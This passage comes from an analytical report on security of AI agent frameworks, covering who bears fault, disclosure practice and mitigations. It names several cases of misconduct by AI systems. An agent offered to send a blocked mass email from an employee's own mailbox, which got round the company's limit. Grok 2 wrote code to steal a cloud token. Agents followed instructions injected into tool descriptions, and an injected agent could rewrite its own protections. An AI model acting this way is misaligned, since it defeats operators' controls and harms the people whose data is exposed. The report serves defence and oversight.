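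Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because an agent must explicitly decide to hand over a conversation, and the next agent sees all of it. In CrewAI, the orchestrator may summarise a request and remove the signs of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing one feature at a time.

### Failing to refuse is not the same as being broken into

Nguyen and Husain count an attack as successful whenever the agent doesn't reject the request, and they conclude that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded. Their definition includes attempts that an outside safeguard then blocked. For example, Grok 2 in CrewAI wrote and ran code to steal a cloud access token, but it obtained no token because the test system wasn't running on Google's cloud. This is still a serious failure by the model, and the code might have worked on a real Google server.

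In other "successes", the model made up its answer. When asked to read a page at an internal address that didn't exist, Grok 2 invented the page, and when asked to search for hidden passwords, it returned an encoded version of "Hello world!". The researchers describe one of the 13 scenarios as a baseline test in which the user asks for legitimate student data, yet they counted an answer as a success for the attacker. In seven others, the attacker only tried to learn about the agents, their instructions or their tools.

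The refusals are just as mixed, and include cases in which a model claimed it couldn't do something it had the tools to do, or agents passed a request back and forth without making progress. An agent that stalls on a malicious request may also stall on a legitimate one. The refusal rates of 52.3% and 30.8% therefore don't measure how secure the two frameworks are.

The models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro, have all been superseded, and Microsoft no longer develops AutoGen. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a framework today.

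### Other tests with the same model

A later comparison reversed the order. *SADF* (2026), a set of tests prepared for security conferences, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout and found that attacks compromised the agent in 11.9% of runs with CrewAI, 18.1% with LangChain and 20.0% with AutoGen, compared with 15.6% without any framework. The evidence is weak because the tools were simulated, the 640 runs for each framework consisted of 32 attacks repeated 20 times, and the project's public files still contain earlier fabricated results, which its makers have labelled as such. But the reversal does show that the Cal Poly ranking is not very reliable.

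*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs with one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It counted a security break when, for example, an agent used a forbidden tool or adopted an attacker's goal. The average break rate was 0.29 for LangGraph, 0.48 for CrewAI and 0.51 for AutoGPT. These rates aren't meant to rank implementations, and the tests kept differences such as the range of tools when these were part of a design. In two of the agents, turning off persistent memory cut some kinds of break by up to 35%. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between designs, because only the memory changed.

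*WebTrap Park* (2026) found a similar spread among web agents that all used GPT-4o. Their security scores ranged from 61.67% for Skyvern to 77.41% for Agent-E.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) provides the most useful evidence for dividing the blame. It tested attacks delivered through updated tool descriptions in seven frameworks, using the same model in each. One attack made the agent carry out extra operations in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but in none of 300 in OpenCode, although both had received the same added instructions. The researchers think the frameworks' own prompts and the way they organise the work may explain the difference. A framework can apparently make a model more or less likely to go along with a weak attack, but the strongest attack succeeded in every task in all seven frameworks.

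A framework's influence on a model through its prompts is different from a vulnerability in the code. If CrewAI's prompts make a model slightly more obedient, there may be no faulty line to fix and no advisory to issue, and the same prompts may make the agent better at its work.

### Deciding who is responsible

A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have stopped the attack with the information they had, and often more than one party could have.

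Suppose the phone company builds its agent on a framework without known flaws, connects it to the order database and puts it on a public website without a login. Anyone can then read customers' orders. The company is at fault, because the framework's maker couldn't have known that the page was public or the data private, and no update to the framework would help.

The framework bears more of the fault when it creates the exposure itself. According to Callahan, Check Point found that Google's ADK included a development assistant that could run code, required no login by default and didn't appear in the list of applications. Google's own command for deploying an agent to its cloud also published the assistant, so a developer who followed the instructions would have exposed it without knowing it existed. Callahan reports that Google at first refused to call this a bug, then partly fixed it and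 paid $3,133.70. morphic could find no Google advisory that confirmed the whole account. If it is accurate, most of the responsibility is Google's, even though the developer chose to deploy.

Fault is harder to assign when the documentation warns of the danger. Intelligibberish's *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK Could Let Attackers Hijack Enterprise* (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation as warning that the filters in Semantic Kernel's vector store should not be set by untrusted sources, "including by LLM inputs". Such a warning would normally shift some of the blame to a developer who ignored it, but in the hotel example, the framework's default search function put the model's argument into the filter. Developers who kept the default would have broken the rule without writing a filter, so the warning does little to excuse Microsoft.

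Langflow's makers turned on automatic login, a documented but dangerous option, by default. That was a bad decision for software that people often put on the internet. Operators who left it on after CISA had listed attacks that used it share the blame, because by then the danger was public and turning the option off was easy. By contrast, LangChain's query-writing chain for graph databases won't start until the developer acknowledges the risk. A developer who then connects it to an account that can delete records is mostly responsible.

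Fault can also depend on what an option's name leads developers to expect. Forkast links a 2026 flaw in the Langroid framework to code that ran `eval` with the `full_eval` setting on and Python's built-in functions still available. A developer who turned on such a setting for text from strangers, knowing that it allowed any code to run, would be largely to blame. If Langroid had led developers to expect a restricted evaluator, the fault would be in the framework.

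A framework can also have a flaw that affects hardly anyone. Microsoft (2026) says that the part of AutoGen Studio exploited in the AutoJack attack was never included in a PyPI release, so people who installed AutoGen Studio from PyPI were not exposed. The mistake was still Microsoft's, because the service accepted commands from the machine it ran on without a proper check. The flaw is evidence about how developers build such services, but it does not show that customers were harmed.

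The fault lies in the model when everything around it works as intended and its judgement is the only protection. The clearest case is the agent that reads security logs and ignores an intrusion. The undeserved refund is less clear, because the model was deceived, but the phone company knew its refund rules and could have put them in the tool. Thacker would call the missing limit the root cause and the injection only the delivery mechanism. That description is more useful to whoever has to fix the system, though a better model would also have prevented the loss.

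### Which fault each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Fault it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A code audit that leads to an advisory and a fix | A defect in the framework | How many applications let an attacker reach it |
| The same application built in two frameworks | Weaknesses in the design, settings and shared tools | Framework flaws that the chosen attacks don't touch |
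| The same model run in several frameworks | An effect of the framework on how often the model goes along with an attack | Whether the cause is a defect, a prompt or a difference in the test |
| A penetration test of one company's agent | Faults in that application, and sometimes in its framework | How common those faults are elsewhere |
| Repeated attacks on a model | The model's tendency to follow bad instructions | What an attacker would gain in a real system |

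Check Point's findings belong in the first row, Unit 42's in the second and the Cal Poly study's in the third. Counting the findings in each row can't settle where the fault lies, because an audit of framework code will mostly find framework flaws, and a month of attacks on models will mostly find models that can be deceived.

To measure what share of real harm comes from each source, researchers would need a large set of incidents, each investigated for faults in the framework, the application and the model. The KEV catalog comes closest to a record of real attacks, but it lists only flaws that have a CVE.

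## Disclosure, patching and limiting the damage

Users of a flawed framework stay exposed until they run a repaired version. Normally a researcher reports the flaw privately, and the maker confirms it, writes a fix and releases a new version. The maker also publishes an advisory, which databases such as OSV copy. Scanning tools check a company's software against those databases and raise an alert when they find a match. The company's developers then test the new version, install it and restart their agents.

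The three LangGraph flaws that Yarden Porat reported went through this process, and Check Point lists a CVE and a patch for each. Several of Check Point's other findings did not reach the advisory stage.

### A report that Google first rejected

Google at first denied that the hidden development assistant in its ADK was a bug. According to Callahan, an attacker who ran code through the assistant could reach API keys and Google Cloud service accounts, the identities that programs use there. Google later partly fixed the problem but issued no CVE. Callahan sees a "denial-before-fix" culture among vendors, but gives only Google as an example.

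Callahan doesn't report Google's reasoning. Google's own deployment command put the development assistant on the internet. That weakens an argument a maker could otherwise fairly make, that such an assistant is supposed to run code and nobody should put one online.

Such disputes can leave users unaware that there is anything to fix, because the vendor usually writes the advisory, and many large vendors also assign the CVE identifiers for their own products. If a vendor refuses, the researcher can ask another organisation that assigns CVEs, go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, or publish without an identifier.

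A bounty can show that a vendor took a finding seriously even if the vendor issued no CVE. According to Callahan, bounties for the 11 flaws Check Point found totaled $17,133.70. Microsoft's checkpoint flaw and a flaw in Google's assistant accounted for 77% of that, though neither received a CVE. Google did issue CVE-2026-4810 for a similarly described flaw in ADK, which may be the same as the assistant flaw.

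### Cloudflare's missing advisories

Check Point broke the isolation between customers on Cloudflare's Workers service, which uses a runtime called workerd. Check Point Research's *10th August* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's Code Mode inherited five flaws from workerd, two of which Cloudflare rated critical. Cloudflare fixed its own service, so its hosting customers had nothing to install.

But people can also download workerd from npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and run it themselves. Shahar Tal told Nexus Podcast that Cloudflare declined to issue CVEs or advisories, citing a policy for the project. Tal says the release notes for the mid-June 2026 version, which completed the fixes, don't mention them. Someone who had kept the January version would have learned of the vulnerabilities only from the news.

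Cloudflare has a partial defence, because it warns in workerd's README that workerd "is not a hardened sandbox" and tells users to run possibly malicious code inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine. Users who followed that advice had a second barrier, but they would still have wanted to know that the first had failed, because an attacker who escapes from workerd can reach whatever else is in the virtual machine, including the agent's keys.

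Cloudflare's past advisories also weaken the case for silence, because they show that it could have issued one for the two critical flaws. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workerd* lists a 2023 CVE for a memory flaw that an attacker could exploit only if workerd could allocate 160 GB of memory. The flaw never threatened Cloudflare's hosting service, so the CVE was useful only to people running workerd themselves. Exploit Intel's *Cloudflare Vulnerabilities and Affected Products* includes a 2026 CVE for another Cloudflare project, which the company had already archived.

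Other sandbox makers also withhold CVEs, but under a narrower rule. By default, gVisor assigns no CVE when a flaw's effects stay inside a single sandbox, according to its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. That exception wouldn't cover the workerd flaws, which could expose one customer's data to another.

### What a dependency scanner can see

A dependency is a package that another program needs to run. Suppose the phone company's agent uses an in-house package for handling returns, and that package requires langchain-core. The agent's list of requirements names only the returns package, so a scanner will miss LangChain if it reads that list instead of every installed package. Red Hat's customers could likewise have had LangChain's prompt-loading flaw in their systems without knowing they used LangChain.

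Once the scanner has the names and version numbers, it checks them against published advisories. If it finds langchain-core 1.2.20, it can match that to the advisory for CVE-2026-34070, which covers versions before 1.2.22. The scanner generally doesn't examine the code for unknown flaws. If no advisory matches, it reports the same result whether the package is safe, it has a flaw that nobody has found, or its maker fixed a flaw without announcing it.

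Some companies try to fill the gap by compiling their own lists. Aikido's *workerd is vulnerable to Use After Free* (2026) describes a memory flaw that Cloudflare fixed in release 1.20260430.1, and labels it "Pre-CVE". A week earlier, Aikido had listed another workerd memory flaw, fixed in 1.20260421.1. A January 2026 version has both flaws, which may or may not be among the five that Check Point found. Aikido sells a scanner that uses this list, so it gains from the shortage of official advisories, but it did give users a version number to check.

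Tal says the number of CVEs doesn't matter and that an advisory would be enough, because automated tools could then prompt developers to update. A blog post is less effective for this. Cloudflare (2026) published an account in September of a different flaw, in its Containers service, that is useful to readers but doesn't give a scanner a package and version to match.

### Updating quickly without installing malware

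Teams should normally update as soon as they hear about a flaw, since attackers reached Langflow servers within 20 hours of a disclosure. But the newest release of a package can be malicious. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, which many agents use to reach model providers. According to The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026), the malicious packages were available for only about forty minutes, yet the security company CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500. Check Point Research describes a campaign that planted malware in more than 400 npm packages. The malware ran during installation and stole developers' tokens.

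Many developers therefore pin each dependency to a chosen version and wait before accepting new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages, but it would have left a Langflow server exposed when the first attack arrived. A sensible compromise is for teams to delay routine updates but install security fixes as soon as they have checked that the fixes match the maker's advisory. Advisories also matter because without one a team can't tell an urgent fix from a routine release.

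Pinning is also how old flaws survive, and it may help explain why so many downloads of LangChain are of old releases.

### What changes after an upgrade

Installing a fixed version may not turn on all of its protections. LangChain and CrewAI have handled this differently from one fix to the next:

| Change | Active after the upgrade? | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain no longer looks up secrets automatically when it rebuilds objects | Yes | Turn the lookup back on only for trusted data |
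| LangGraph can refuse to rebuild unapproved types from msgpack checkpoints | No | Turn on strict mode and list the application's own types |
| LangChain's chain for querying graph databases requires an acknowledgement of the risk | Yes | Limit the database account before acknowledging it |
| CrewAI has removed its code interpreter | Yes | Connect an external sandbox if the agent needs to run code |
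| CrewAI's tools check file paths and web addresses | Yes, unless `CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS` is set | Look for that variable in the server's settings |

Because LangChain's disclosure policy covers only default settings, the company has an incentive to make those defaults safer. If it turned on LangGraph's strict mode by default, most users would be safer, and the policy might not cover reports about applications whose developers had turned it off.

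### Isolating the code

Since no team can patch a flaw before anyone knows about it, developers also need to limit what an attacker gains.

Isolation by the operating system or a virtual machine limits the damage from flaws that let an attacker run code, such as unsafe deserialization, an exposed interpreter or a vulnerable PDF parser. Restrictions inside the programming language are a poor substitute. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, describes how Cyera's researchers escaped from seven products that used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a JavaScript program. The products blocked obviously dangerous modules but not `ctypes`, which let Python code reach the surrounding JavaScript program. `ctypes` also made it possible to bypass CrewAI's fallback.

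The makers of the seven products disagreed about who should fix this. The workflow company n8n moved Python to a runner separate from its main service. Others archived the affected component, and some said that whoever deploys the software has to isolate it. Underhill lists CVEs for four of the products, with scores from 8.3 to 9.9. langchain-sandbox is one of the three without a CVE, so its users could face the same scanning gap as workerd users.

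Strong isolation takes time and memory because each task needs its own process, container or virtual machine. Cloudflare chose a lighter design for Workers. It says tens of thousands of customers can share one operating-system process, which lets their code start quickly, but acknowledges that a single flaw allowing arbitrary memory reads could leak data between customers. According to Cloudflare's *security model*, the company reduces this risk by separating customers according to trust. For example, a free customer never shares a process with an enterprise customer.

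Cloudflare can run agent-written code in a small Worker on the same machine as the program that requested it, or even in the same thread. Cloudflare says the main drawback is that the agent has to write JavaScript. This setup may be reasonable for short calculations on public data, but code that handles payroll records should run in a separate virtual machine.

Separate containers can still leak data if they use the same disk one after another. Researchers at Accomplish found a flaw in Cloudflare Containers that could expose data left by earlier customers' programs, and IBM's testers also found leftover files on the agent-building platform. Container operators therefore have to erase storage between users as well as keep programs separate while they run.

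### Limiting outbound connections

An outbound limit is a firewall rule that allows the agent's host to contact only certain addresses. It blocks many request forgery attacks and makes it harder to send stolen data out. Eykholt and colleagues recommend allowing only explicitly authorised destinations. This would have stopped the IBM team from connecting the GitHub assistant's container to the team's own server.

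Like the lists of permitted addresses inside some tools, this rules out open-ended web research and needs maintenance. Even a correct list can fail if an approved service can forward data, as when OpenAI's experimental agents broke out through a package manager.

### Permissions and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. It limits the damage from almost every flaw, including prompt injection that leads to an ordinary tool call. A flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building chatbots, shows what can happen without it. The security vendor Varonis found that someone with basic editing permission could add malicious Python to one agent. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), the code ran with excessive privileges in an environment shared by all the agents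 in a project, so one compromised agent could control the others, read chat logs and steal credentials.

Narrow permissions are harder to manage. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that IBM reviewed, has separate lists of permitted actions for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which list takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may loosen the rules or make mistakes that an audit can't catch, because a rule can be valid without matching what its author intended.

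The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. OpenClaw usually runs with its user's full permissions, so an injected instruction could in principle lead it to rewrite its configuration and turn off its protections. IBM's researchers consider this a consequence of letting the agent act as the user, not a bug that a patch could remove. The developer has to enforce the limits somewhere the agent can't change them, such as in the database or on a separate firewall.

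Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. This helps against path traversal, request forgery and flaws like LangGrinch that leak environment variables. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* (2026) describes further safeguards, including automatic revocation of leaked tokens, which scanning tools can recognise, and permissions limited to particular resources.

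Token expiry reduces reliability somewhat, because a long task may stop when its token runs out and the program can't get another. As with Langflow's shorter-lived tokens, expiry also does little against an attacker who can request new ones. A one-hour limit won't slow malware that uses a token immediately.

### Logins, approvals and logs

Requiring a login on an agent server stops strangers from sending it commands directly. This protection was missing in many of the Langflow attacks and in Google's hidden assistant. Adding a login takes little effort on an internal server, but it isn't an option for a public chatbot, which anyone is meant to be able to use. Tal told Nexus Podcast that attackers once needed an open port or an unusual interface, but can now talk to the agent. The Dialogflow attacker would have had a valid account, so a login needs to be combined with limits on what each account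 may do.

Human approval is meant to catch risky tool calls that the software would otherwise run. It works only if the person understands what they are approving, which IBM's hidden instructions prevented. In one case described by The Hacker News, an employee asked an assistant to send a mass email. The company's system refused because there were too many recipients, so the assistant offered to send it from the employee's own mailbox. The employee agreed without realising that this bypassed the company's limit.

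The company, unnamed in the article, then added a rule that blocks messages to more than fifty external domains and shows the user an explanation of the planned action. A fixed rule is better than an approval request when the company can define the danger in advance. Approval is still useful for rare actions with serious consequences, such as closing a customer's account, because staff are more likely to read one request a week than one every minute.

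Logs of tool calls help a company discover an attack and trace what the attacker did. They need to record which user's request led to each call, what arguments the model supplied and what the tool returned. Ordinary server logs often lack these details. SC Media reports that the Dialogflow attack was almost undetectable in Google's Cloud Logging. Google patched the service between April and June 2026, but Varonis still advised customers to search their agents by hand for unauthorised code.

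IBM's testers found that monitoring often reacted only after an agent had acted, because checking beforehand would have slowed the agent down. Full logs also collect private conversations, so they need protection too. A company can route agent traffic through a gateway that records it, but The Hacker News points out that an agent running inside Salesforce or Microsoft 365 may never pass through that gateway. LiteLLM was itself such a gateway, so adding one also adds software that attackers can compromise.

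### One compromised host, four configurations

Suppose an attacker uses an unpatched flaw to run commands on the phone company's agent host, which holds keys for the order database, payment processor, email service and model provider. The company has 200,000 customers, and 40 different customers contact the agent each hour.

With outbound limits, a firewall outside the host permits connections only to those four services. With scoped credentials, a separate service issues one-hour tokens when a customer logs in. These tokens let the agent read that customer's orders, refund their purchases to the original card, and email their registered address. The token for the model provider also expires after an hour.

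| What the attacker can reach | Neither protection | Outbound limits only | Scoped credentials only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | All 200,000 customers' | All 200,000 customers' | Those of customers who log in during the attack | Those of customers who log in during the attack |
| Refunds | Any that the payment key allows | Any that the payment key allows | Those customers' purchases, to the original cards | Those customers' purchases, to the original cards |
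| An internal billing server without a password | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A way to send data out | Any internet server | Email, or the attacker's own account with the model provider | Any internet server | The attacker's own account with the model provider |
| Stolen keys after losing access to the host | Until the company replaces them | Until the company replaces them | For up to an hour | For up to an hour |

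If the attacker stays for six hours, scoped credentials reduce the number of exposed customers from 200,000 to about 240, or 40 an hour. Scoped credentials also make logs more useful, because discovering the attack after one hour would reduce the number to about 40. Without them, the attacker might copy the whole database in minutes, before anyone had read an alert.

Outbound limits alone leave all the orders readable. The first IBM test had a similar problem, because the assistant needed the cloud storage that also held other projects' code. A firewall that let the assistant use that storage wouldn't have protected those projects. To protect them, the assistant's credentials had to give access only to the project under repair.

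The remaining route through the model provider is like the one researchers used to get files out of Claude Cowork. The phone company could close it by sending model requests through a relay outside the host. The relay would add the company's own key and reject any other, so the host would never need to hold that key.

The protection also depends on the token service checking each customer's login itself. If the service relies on the agent to report who is logged in, an attacker on the host can name one customer after another and collect tokens for all 200,000.
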